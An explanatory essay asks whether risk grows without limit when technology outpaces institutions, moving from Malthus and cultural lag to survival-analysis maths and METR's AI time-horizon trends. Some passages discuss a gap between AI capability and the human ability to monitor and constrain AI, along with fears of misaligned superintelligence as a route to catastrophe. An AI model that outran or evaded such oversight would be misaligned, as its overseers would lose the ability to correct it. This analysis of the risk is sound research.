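# Does Risk Grow Without Limit When Technology Outpaces Institutions?

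## The argument and where it comes from

Societies rely on laws, institutions, customs and technical safeguards to keep their tools from doing serious harm, and many writers have worried that the tools improve faster than the safeguards. The usual argument is that technology advances exponentially while law, institutions and ethics change slowly, so the gap between them keeps widening. They conclude that the danger to society must grow without limit. People have made versions of this argument about nuclear weapons, genetics and nanotechnology, and they now make it about artificial intelligence (AI).

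The argument rests on two quantities. Capability (C) is what a society's technology enables people or machines to do, including harm. Constraint (K) is the laws, institutions, norms and technical safeguards that keep capability from causing disaster. Each has a proportional growth rate per year, g for capability and k for constraint, so if capability grows by 5% a year and constraint by 2%, g is 0.05 and k is 0.02. The gap is the shortfall of constraint behind capability. Writers sometimes define it as a difference (C minus K), sometimes as a ratio (C divided by K), and sometimes as a lag (the number of years by which constraint trails capability).

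Set out in steps, with the question that tests each one, the argument looks like this:

1. Capability grows faster than constraint; g is greater than k. Which growth curves does this assume, and do the records of technology and law bear them out?
2. One can compare capability with constraint, so that it makes sense to speak of a gap. Can anyone measure either, and in what units?
3. Danger depends on the gap. How does a shortfall of constraint turn into an actual chance of catastrophe, and does it matter who holds the capability?
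4. Nothing closes the gap. Does growing danger, or growing wealth, call forth more constraint, and does it come in time?
5. Therefore risk diverges, meaning that it grows without limit. What can that mean, when no probability can exceed 1? (The usual answer uses the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has yet happened.)

Most people who put the argument forward argue for the first step and take the next three for granted.

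### Malthus's two curves

The first famous argument of this kind was about food. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while food grows arithmetically, increasing by the same amount. He took his factor from the United States, where food was plentiful, people married early, and the population had doubled in 25 years. For food, he supposed that Britain, with the best possible policy, might double its output in the first 25 years and then add that same quantity again every 25 years, though he thought this was absurdly generous.

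Malthus's example starts with seven million people in Britain and enough food for them. The first three columns below give his figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Years from start | Population (millions) | Food for (millions) | Difference (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 | 2.0 |
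| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 | 3.2 |

Malthus extended the same two series to the whole world. After 225 years, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10, and after 300 years it would be 4,096 to 13.

Here population corresponds to capability and food to constraint. Population doubles every 25 years, so g stays at about 2.8% a year. Food increases by the same amount in each 25-year period, so k falls towards zero, from 2.8% a year in the first period to 1.6% in the second and 0.9% in the fourth. Starting with more food would delay the shortage but could not prevent it.

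Malthus had two advantages over the people who later applied this reasoning to technology. He measured food by the number of people it would feed, so he could subtract it from population in the same unit. The shortfall, seventy-seven million people with nothing to eat, is also itself the harm, so he needed no further theory of how the gap does damage. Anyone who makes the argument about technology has to supply both a common unit and a theory of damage.

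Malthus did not, however, expect the 77 million ever to exist, because people cannot live without food. When population outgrows the food supply, wages fall and food prices rise. The poor delay marriage and struggle to raise children, so population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers, cultivate new land and manure existing fields. Food production catches up, labourers become tolerably comfortable again, and the cycle restarts. Malthus therefore predicted that misery would always hold population to the food supply. In his account, unequal growth causes lasting but limited distress among the poor, and the claim that it leads to unlimited danger was added later.

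Even the prediction Malthus did make failed, for two reasons. First, he underestimated how much food production could grow. He thought it contrary to everything known about land that output could go on doubling. By the middle of the twentieth century, as Bertrand Russell wrote in *The Impact of Science on Society*, machinery, fertilisers and improved breeds had raised the yield per acre and per hour of work, and better transport let a country such as Britain feed more people than its own soil could support. Second, he underestimated how far birth rates could fall. He knew that people delayed marriage for fear of poverty, but he counted the delay as another source of vice and thought it too weak to bring the poor any lasting improvement. Birth rates in the West then fell so far that, as Russell noted, they falsified the doctrine "for the time being". Russell still thought Malthus right about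 the densely populated countries of the East, and he warned that unchecked population growth would eventually drag everybody down to the same misery.

The 225 years Malthus considered ended in 2023, which allows a rough check. The world then had about eight billion people, up from roughly one billion in his day. Food production must have grown about as much to keep them alive, which is close to the tenfold rise he considered beyond any conceivable exertion. Population grew about eightfold, nowhere near 512-fold, and its growth has slowed since the 1960s because birth rates fell without a general famine forcing them down. Malthus underestimated how much food production could grow, but he was much further off about how population growth would change. Anyone who applies his reasoning to technology has to ask whether constraint must grow by small equal steps, and whether capability keeps growing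 regardless of the trouble it causes.

### Lag, folly and pace

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn brought technology into the argument in 1922 with his concept of "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (machines, factories, houses, raw materials) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and policies through which people adjust to material conditions). He claimed that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. In modern times, he argued, material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, during which people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist.

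Ogburn's examples are modest, and one is forest conservation in the United States. Cutting freely was a sensible policy while settlers were few and trees were many. He reckoned that the country needed a conservation policy from about 1875 but did not begin one in earnest until about 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. Another example is industrial accidents. Machines had made serious injury at work common long before American states passed laws that gave injured workers near-automatic compensation. Germany had such a plan in 1884, so the idea was already available. Ogburn attributed the delay to ordinary obstacles. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and reforms that help one class of people often cost another class money.

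Ogburn's gap is a lag measured in years, and in both of these cases it ended. Such delays add up to unlimited danger only if they lengthen, or if new changes arrive before society has absorbed the old ones. Ogburn did believe that inventions were arriving faster and faster, and the later argument seems to grow out of that belief, but he went no further than calling his time a period of maladjustment.

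According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, the idea was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, and many intellectuals kept using it after critics had soundly attacked it as subjective. The critics had a point, because calling a law late requires somebody to decide when it was due, and Ogburn admitted that in some of his cases this was more a matter of opinion than of fact. A more basic objection is that two parts of a culture can change at different rates without either lagging behind the other. Spelling, for example, changes more slowly than clothing, and this endangers nobody. A difference in speed becomes a problem only when the faster-changing part depends on the slower one for something that the slower one no longer does well enough.

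After the atomic bomb, the argument took a darker, moral form. In a lecture in November 1949, Russell asked whether a scientific society could be stable in the physicist's sense, as a spinning top is stable until it slows down. He saw a race between people's skill in achieving their ends and their folly in choosing them. He thought humanity had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence, and that survival would no longer be certain if it gained knowledge and competence while remaining foolish. He warned that unless wisdom grew as much as knowledge, "increase of knowledge will be increase of sorrow".

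The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that k must keep up with g. The second does not depend on how fast either one grows. Russell held that if people are foolish enough about what they want, every gain in skill makes things worse, even if their folly never changes. On this second reading, danger rises with capability itself, and a society with static institutions is in trouble as soon as its technology improves. Russell did not say it was too late for institutions to catch up. He thought that a single world authority could end war, and that the next few years would decide whether the future was much better or much worse than the past.

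Russell also acknowledged that knowledge and wisdom are hard to compare. In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, he wrote that most people would agree that knowledge has far outgrown that of any earlier age without a matching increase in wisdom, but that they stop agreeing once anyone tries to define wisdom. His own definition began with a sense of proportion, the ability to give every important factor in a problem its due weight. He added that the spread of specialised knowledge had made this harder. If he is right, growth in capability can itself weaken constraint. The astronomer Carl Sagan repeated the worry in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he wrote that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise to the same degree.

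Lawyers and business writers kept the comparison of rates but left out wisdom. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes stated as a law that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. This is nearly Malthus's argument, except that Malthus specified his slow curve exactly, while "incrementally" could describe several. If it means equal steps, the growth rate of institutions, k, falls towards zero, as food's growth rate did in Malthus. If it means a small but steady percentage, k stays above zero, and the gap behaves quite differently. A standard reply to Downes is that technology develops within society, not outside it. Firms build what they expect people to adopt, and inventions can spread no faster than people can adapt to them. Where that holds, technology's growth rate, g, cannot exceed k by much for long. The reply is weaker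 for a weapon that needs only one willing buyer than for a product that needs millions.

In 2011, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote about the "pacing problem". He argued that genetics, robotics, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience were advancing at unprecedented speed, while government oversight had stagnated and was falling further behind. His short definition, in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, is that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". This factual claim about law can be tested against records of rule-making.

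Some of the problems Marchant describes come from the limits of regulators' responsibilities rather than their speed. He told ASU News that regulators have traditionally judged whether a product is safe and whether it works, but new technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside that task. Working faster would not let an agency answer questions that no law had assigned to it. Marchant wanted more adaptive governance, with companies, think tanks and academics sharing the work. He did not want regulators to write twenty-year statutes for technologies that nobody yet understood, because such statutes would be obsolete in six months. He clearly believes that people can narrow the gap, so he too does not conclude that risk must grow without limit.

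### The argument today

In October 2026 the argument acquired an equation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap"

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has real consequences, at time t, and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The second term corresponds to constraint, K, in its preventive part; they treat recovery after a catastrophe separately. If the first term rises by more per year than the second, G widens. That much is arithmetic, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it is only arithmetic. It gives no evidence that AI capability is in fact outrunning control.

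They are just as careful to say what the equation leaves out. Neither term has an agreed measure. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and the choice of scales and weights would change both the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to grow. A single total could also hide one fatal weakness behind improvements elsewhere. The equation also doesn't specify the probability of catastrophe or the level at which the gap becomes unsafe. Without that level, knowing whether the gap is growing reveals very little about whether it is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards are adequate as long as the gap stays below 10 units. A gap that grows from 2 to 6 triples but stays safe, while one that stays at 12 for decades is unsafe the whole time, even though it never widens.

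Sienicki and Sienicki compare the typical time between important changes to AI systems with the time that institutions need to assess a change and respond to it. When institutions take longer, control lags in something like Ogburn's sense. But existing restrictions may already cover the change, or developers may hold a system back until the response is ready. A lag is worrying when developers repeatedly put systems into use before anyone can assess or constrain their effects. Whether this happens depends on the particular developers and systems.

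Despite such cautions, the simple version remains popular among people who fear the worst from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, and 106 of these were pessimistic. When they grouped the pessimists' reasoning by mechanism, "technology outpaces human oversight" appeared in 11 chains of reasoning, while 14 relied on a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, pursuing goals that have no place for people. The count shows that the argument is in regular use, but the guests of one podcast are not a sample of expert opinion, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any of the reasoning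 was sound.

Their more useful finding is that optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same picture of current technology but differ over what it will do next and how the world will respond. Statements of present fact made up 38.6% of the premises in the opposing arguments about existential risk but only 19.0% of the underlying disagreements. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the disagreements. Claims about cause and effect were also over-represented among the disagreements.

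The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually enough that they can, and argues that every technological breakthrough in history has led people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, so he argues that guaranteeing permanent safety would require keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. Past countermeasures do not reassure him, because people survived their earlier mistakes and could correct them, whereas an existential catastrophe would allow no second attempt.

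## What it means for risk to diverge

The argument concludes that risk grows without limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, but several related quantities can grow without limit. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, provides the terms for distinguishing them. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) traces the field back to a table of deaths that John Graunt drew up in 1662.

### Hazard and survival

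Suppose the hazard rate (h), the yearly chance of a first catastrophe, is 0.1%. A society then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the first year, about a 99.8% chance (0.999 × 0.999) of getting through two, and about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. If the hazard changes from year to year, the chance of getting through the whole period is still the product of the yearly chances of survival.

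Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, turns this multiplication into addition. Let S be the survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t. In a very short interval dt, a society that has survived so far faces a chance h × dt of catastrophe, so S falls by S × h × dt. In other words,

dS/dt = −hS.

Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional rate of change, which is also the rate of change of the natural logarithm of S:

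d(ln S)/dt = −h.

At the start S is 1, so ln S is 0. Adding up the changes from then on gives ln S = −H, where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. Therefore

S = e^(−H).

A cumulative hazard of 0.05 leaves a 95% chance of survival, 1 leaves 37%, and 10 leaves 0.005%. Cumulative hazard can keep growing as the chance of survival approaches zero, so risk in this sense can grow without limit even though no probability exceeds 1. The hazard rate also has no upper limit, because it is a rate rather than a probability. A hazard rate of 2 per year leaves a 13.5% chance of survival if it lasts a year, and 99.5% if it lasts a day.

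The formula is exact when danger acts continuously. When h is the chance of catastrophe over a whole year or century, Stanford University's *Survival analysis* adds up −ln(1 − h) instead of h. At 0.1% a year, the correction barely changes the chance of surviving 1,000 years (36.77% instead of 36.79%). At 20% a century, it lowers the chance of surviving five centuries from 37% to 33%.

### Three paths from the same starting point

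Three hypothetical societies all start with a hazard of 0.1% a year. In the first, the hazard stays constant. In the second, it is 0.1/(100 + t) after t years, so it halves in the first century and keeps falling. In the third, it falls by 2% every year. Their chances of survival are as follows.

| Years from start | Constant hazard | Hazard of 0.1/(100 + t) | Hazard falling 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
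| 100 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 79% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 40% | 95% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 95% |

With a constant hazard of 0.1% per year, H grows by 1 every thousand years and the average wait for catastrophe is 1,000 years. A smaller constant hazard only lengthens the wait. Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that, at a constant level of risk, the chance of extinction would have to be below two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years.

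Surprisingly, the society whose hazard is 0.1/(100 + t) is certain to suffer catastrophe eventually, even though its hazard falls to one in ten million a year after a million years. Its cumulative hazard is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/100), which grows very slowly but without limit. The society has an even chance of lasting about 102,000 years, but its average lifespan is infinite because a small chance of lasting enormously long outweighs everything else in the average. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the average is infinite whenever the probability of survival falls as a power of time with an exponent of 1 or less, and here the exponent is 0.1.

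If the hazard starts at 0.001 a year and falls by 2% a year, it adds up to 0.001/0.02, or 0.05, over the whole future. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, describes such totals as "years at risk". Here the infinite future is as dangerous as 50 years at the starting level. Toby Ord gives a similar example in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*. If existential risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to living within a fixed budget of risk for all time.

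Risk can diverge, meaning that catastrophe is eventually certain, even if each year is safer than the last. For there to be a chance of surviving for ever, the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough that its total over time is finite. If the hazard falls as a power of time, it must fall faster than 1/t. For example, a hazard of 10/(100 + t)² starts at 0.1% a year and adds up to only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of surviving for ever. But a finite total does not guarantee good odds. If the power is 1.01 instead of 2, and the hazard again starts at 0.1%, the total is 10 and the chance of surviving for ever is 0.005%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build economic models of when the total is finite.

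Eubanks shows how a hazard might fall that fast. He imagines storing data on a hard drive, adding a copy on another drive each year and replacing any drives that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever, because the chance that every drive fails at once shrinks so quickly. This assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is also a constant yearly chance of an event that destroys them all, such as a comet strike, the data have no chance of lasting for ever.

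These results about "for ever" may not matter much in practice, because a constant risk makes catastrophe certain only over unlimited time. If the universe becomes uninhabitable in a trillion years, as *what is existential security* supposes for illustration, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1%.

A society also can't easily tell from experience which path it is on. After a century the three societies have survival chances of 90%, 93% and 96%, so most societies of each kind would still exist, with identical records. Engineers face the same difficulty with space habitats. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) takes a 99% chance of surviving a century as a design target, which requires a hazard of about 0.01% a year. Ten years of successful operation cannot establish that the hazard is that low.

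A long record of survival lowers a reasonable estimate of the hazard, but the falling estimate is only weak evidence that a society is getting safer. Suppose the hazard is constant and an observer knows only that it lies between zero and some maximum. Ord shows that, as years pass without catastrophe, the observer's estimate should approach about 1/t, where t is the number of years survived. That is 1% a year after a century and 0.1% after a millennium. The estimate falls because the observer has learned that the higher values are unlikely. It falls even if the true hazard is rising as a power of time, provided that the observer is similarly unsure of its scale. The effect disappears only when the true hazard rises exponentially or faster.

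### Five claims under one name

Someone who says that technological risk diverges could mean any of these:

- The gap between capability and constraint grows without bound.
- The hazard rate keeps rising.
- The hazard rate grows without bound.
- The cumulative hazard is infinite, so catastrophe is certain in the end.
- Expected damage, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, grows without bound.

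As with Sienicki and Sienicki's equation, a growing gap implies nothing about catastrophe by itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much depends on the way the hazard responds, with consumption in place of the gap. In one version of its model, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so if consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by equal amounts in equal periods, without limit. In another version, the hazard rises towards a ceiling, however large consumption becomes. A gap that doubled every decade would be consistent with either kind of hazard, or with a constant one if the gap had no effect on safety.

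If the hazard rate starts above zero and keeps rising forever, catastrophe is eventually certain, because every year adds at least as much to the cumulative hazard H as the first year did. This is true whether or not the hazard has a ceiling, which affects only how soon catastrophe is likely. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival takes 1,000 years to fall to 37%. If the hazard starts at the same level and doubles every 50 years, it takes about 195. A rise that lasts only a century or two doesn't determine the long-run risk, which depends on what the hazard does afterwards.

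The reverse does not hold, because catastrophe can be certain even if the hazard never rises, as with the constant hazard and the hazard of 0.1/(100 + t). A gap that never widens can therefore make catastrophe certain eventually, if it keeps the hazard at a steady level above zero. But for catastrophe to be certain by a particular year, H would have to become infinite by that year, so the hazard rate would have to grow without limit before then. None of the arguments from Malthus onwards has so strong a conclusion.

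Expected damage also depends on how much there is to lose. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses a model in which extinction destroys the value of all later centuries. If every century is worth the same, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk makes extinction more likely, but it also reduces the expected future that would be lost. If centuries instead grow steadily in value, so that the second is worth twice the first and the tenth ten times the first, removing this century's risk is worth five present centuries when the risk is 20% a century and 500 when it is 0.2%, so the expected loss is a hundred times greater at the lower risk.

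Expected damage can grow while the hazard falls. But if a catastrophe can happen only once and destroys a fixed amount, expected damage never exceeds that amount, even if the catastrophe is certain.

### Disasters that people can recover from

The survival formula suits final catastrophes, which can happen only once, but most disasters are not final. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) separates "terminal" risks, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple the people they strike, from "endurable" ones, which may cause great destruction but leave people able to recover or cope. Whether a risk is terminal depends on whose survival is in question, since genocide can be terminal for a people while humanity endures. Bostrom counts even a conventional world war as endurable for humanity, though he adds that this does not make it acceptable.

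If a society recovers after each disaster and faces the same danger again, H is the number of disasters it should expect. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year produces an average of one disaster every thousand years. A hazard of 0.1/(100 + t) produces an average of about 0.24 disasters in the first thousand years and 0.92 in the first million. A hazard that falls 2% a year produces an average of 0.05 over all time. In this case, an infinite H means only that disasters keep recurring, as floods and earthquakes already do.

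The useful measure for such disasters is the expected loss per year, which is the hazard rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the hazard rate falls by 2% a year while the cost rises by 3%, because there is more and more to destroy, the expected loss grows by about 1% a year without limit. Expected damage therefore diverges even though the expected number of disasters over the society's entire future is only 0.05.

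Whether this is alarming depends on how rich the society is becoming. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that some economists treat catastrophes as proportional cuts in consumption. For example, a disaster might permanently cut consumption by 10% and strike once a century on average. If consumption otherwise grows at 2% a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century, so a society that suffers one disaster in that time still ends up about six and a half times richer. The dollar losses grow without limit but remain the same share of income.

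A normally recoverable disaster can become terminal if repairs take too long. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers a habitat with two units that back each other up. The habitat loses both if one fails while the other is under repair. If each unit fails once in ten years on average, the chance of losing both at once is about 4 in 10,000 a year when repairs take a week and about 0.5 in 10,000 when they take a day. Using its own equipment figures, the paper also finds that one-day repairs meet its safety target, while seven-day repairs miss it even before counting faults that disable both units together. Whether losing both units kills anyone depends on how long the stored air, water and power last.

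## How the assumed growth curves decide whether the gap widens

Suppose capability starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and constraint follows the same curve two years behind. In year 10, capability is 1,024 units and constraint is 256. The difference between them has grown from less than 1 unit to 768 and doubles every year, while the ratio has stayed at 4 and the lag at two years. Whether the gap is widening therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

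Whether people believe the gap is widening may depend on the graph they look at. Two curves that grow exponentially at the same rate move further apart on an ordinary scale, but they are parallel straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

The lag L is the number of years since capability was at constraint's current level, so C(t − L) = K(t). The table applies all three measures to the main pairs of curves, using invented numbers and measuring t in years.

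| Capability and constraint | Difference | Ratio | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed copy: C = 2^t, K = 2^(t−2) | 0.75 × 2^t, grows without limit | Stays at 4 | Stays at 2 |
| Exponential and straight line: C = 2^t, K = 1 + t | Grows without limit; 1,013 in year 10 | Grows without limit; 93 in year 10 | t − log₂(1 + t), grows without limit; 6.5 in year 10 |
| Two exponentials: C = e^(gt), K = e^(kt), with g above k | Grows without limit | e^((g−k)t), grows without limit | (1 − k/g)t, grows without limit |
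| Two straight lines: C = 1 + 2t, K = 1 + t | t, grows without limit | Rises towards 2 | t/2, grows without limit |
| S-curve and straight line: C = 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)), K = 1 + t | Peaks at 85 in year 13, closes by year 99 | Peaks at 8.4 in year 9, falls to 1 by year 99 | Climbs to 85, then vanishes by year 99 |
| Growth to infinity in 20 years: C = 20/(20 − t), K = 1 + t | Constraint leads until year 19; infinite by year 20 | Below 1 until year 19; infinite by year 20 | Reaches only 0.95 |
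| Jumps: C = 2^t, K leaps level with C every five years | Returns to 0, but each peak is 32 times the last | Cycles between 1 and 32 | Cycles between 0 and 5 |

The gap widens without limit on every measure only when capability grows exponentially while constraint grows linearly, as in Malthus, or at a slower exponential rate. At the growth rates of 5% and 2% used earlier, capability grows 148-fold in a century and constraint 7-fold, so the ratio between them reaches 20 and constraint lags capability by 60 years.

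When two quantities grow exponentially, the faster-growing one eventually becomes larger, but the difference between them can widen for a very long time first. Suppose capability starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, while constraint starts at 10 and grows 3%. The ratio of capability to constraint immediately begins to fall from 10, and the lag from 115 years. But the difference rises from 90 to about 1,480 over the first 190 years, because 2% of capability is more than 3% of constraint during that time. Constraint catches up after 230 years. A growing difference therefore doesn't show that g exceeds k.

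The length of the lag does not show whether constraint will catch up with capability. In the S-curve example, capability rises quickly and levels off at 100, while constraint grows by 1 unit a year. The lag peaks at 85 years, eighteen months before constraint catches up, because constraint is only then reaching a level that capability passed in year 13. When capability instead grows to infinity, constraint is comfortably ahead for 19 years. It is less than a year behind when capability becomes infinite, but it can never catch up.

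### How long it takes to tell the curves apart

This helps only if someone can tell which pair of curves the world is following. Suppose measurements are accurate to within a factor of two. That is optimistic, and it assumes that capability has a usable scale.

If technology and institutions both grow exponentially, at rates g and k, the ratio between them takes 0.69/(g − k) years to double. With growth rates of 5% and 2%, doubling takes 23 years, and with 5% and 4% it takes 69. Until the ratio has doubled, its growth is hard to tell from no growth at all.

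A straight line and an exponential that start at the same slope take 84 years to differ by a factor of two if growth starts at 2% a year, but ten months if it starts at 200%. At the slower rate, records covering a working lifetime would not show whether Downes's "incrementally" describes a straight line or an exponential. For the two straight lines in the table, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.5 in the first year and reaches 1.9 by year 9, so the first year's rise is a poor guide to where the ratio will end.

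An S-curve falls to half the height of the matching exponential only when it is halfway to its ceiling. That takes 6.7 years for the curve in the table, and would take 13.3 if the ceiling were 10,000 instead of 100. Before the halfway point, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. The curve that reaches infinity in year 20 starts out growing at 5% a year and takes a little over 15 years to reach twice the height of ordinary 5% growth, which leaves fewer than five years before it reaches infinity. If constraint jumps every five years, an observer in the fourth year without a jump has the same recent record as one whose institutions have permanently stopped adding constraint.

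### S-curve or exponential: the case of AI

AI offers an unusually well-documented test of these difficulties. METR, a research non-profit, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then run AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a test score, which cannot pass 100%, a time horizon has no upper limit, so researchers can in principle use it to tell whether growth is exponential. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

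In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the same data supported a plateau at least as well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve is steepest at its inflection point, 6 June 2025, after which yearly gains shrink.

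Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies two parts together. The "base" part is what a language model gains from more data, greater size and ordinary training. The "reasoning" part is what it gains from training to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. They tried S-curves, exponentials and flexible curves called splines for each part. With S-curves, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

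A series of S-curves can look like one exponential when they are multiplied together, because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add. When one technology levels off, total growth slows by that technology's share, and it stops only when the last one levels off. If a new technology arrives before then, growth continues. On this account, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming. Ge and colleagues accepted that such breakthroughs had been common in the past decade, but saw no guarantee of more.

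Ge and colleagues' statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. They reported a mean squared error of 27 for the simple S-curve, 204 for their two-part S-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR had fitted its logarithm. If a curve misses both GPT-4's four-minute horizon and GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by half, the two misses count equally on a logarithmic scale. In squared minutes, the GPT-5 miss counts more than a thousand times as much, so which curve fits best depends largely on the last few models. The choice between differences and ratios therefore affects the fitting method too. Ge and colleagues conceded that the comparison was not fair, that their two-part model had more parameters, and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts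 were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. METR rejected the S-curve because it saw no slowing, and because of the weakness already described, that small changes in data from the early part of the curve produce very different ceilings.

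Independent checks support the trend more than they support the individual horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with better-fitting methods. They did not dispute the exponential growth, and they noted that the method does not build it in, because the horizons are estimated without release dates. They also found that doubling the time a task takes a human does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon were twice what it should be, the line on a logarithmic graph would be higher, but its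 slope, which gives the doubling time, would be the same. The line bends only if the error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if more capable people timed the harder tasks, which outsiders cannot check.

Later measurements were evidence against the plateau. A symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. If the curve was halfway up in June 2025 and passed close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes that August, its ceiling can be no higher than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was not among the 15 and already had a horizon of about five hours when METR added it to its chart in December 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the ceiling. These figures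 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought that much too conservative.

The two-part model took longer to disprove because its forecast diverged from METR's only in July. METR published the test, which used harder and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months rather than reaching a plateau. The old exponential was also wrong, because it was too slow. By Cotra's estimate, the long-run trend implied a horizon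 of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts were fragile, but the forecasts failed because progress sped up.

When constraint follows capability at a fixed lag, faster doubling greatly increases the ratio between them. If the lag is two years and capability doubles every seven months, the ratio is about 11. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag produces a ratio of about 100. Institutions can therefore fall much further behind by this ratio even though they are no further behind in years.

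The strongest remaining doubt is about what is growing, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on the judgement tasks in the November update, where METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates, the extrapolation for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. These findings are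 good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does in messy work, but four months of slower growth are not evidence of an S-curve, because they fit a slower exponential just as well.

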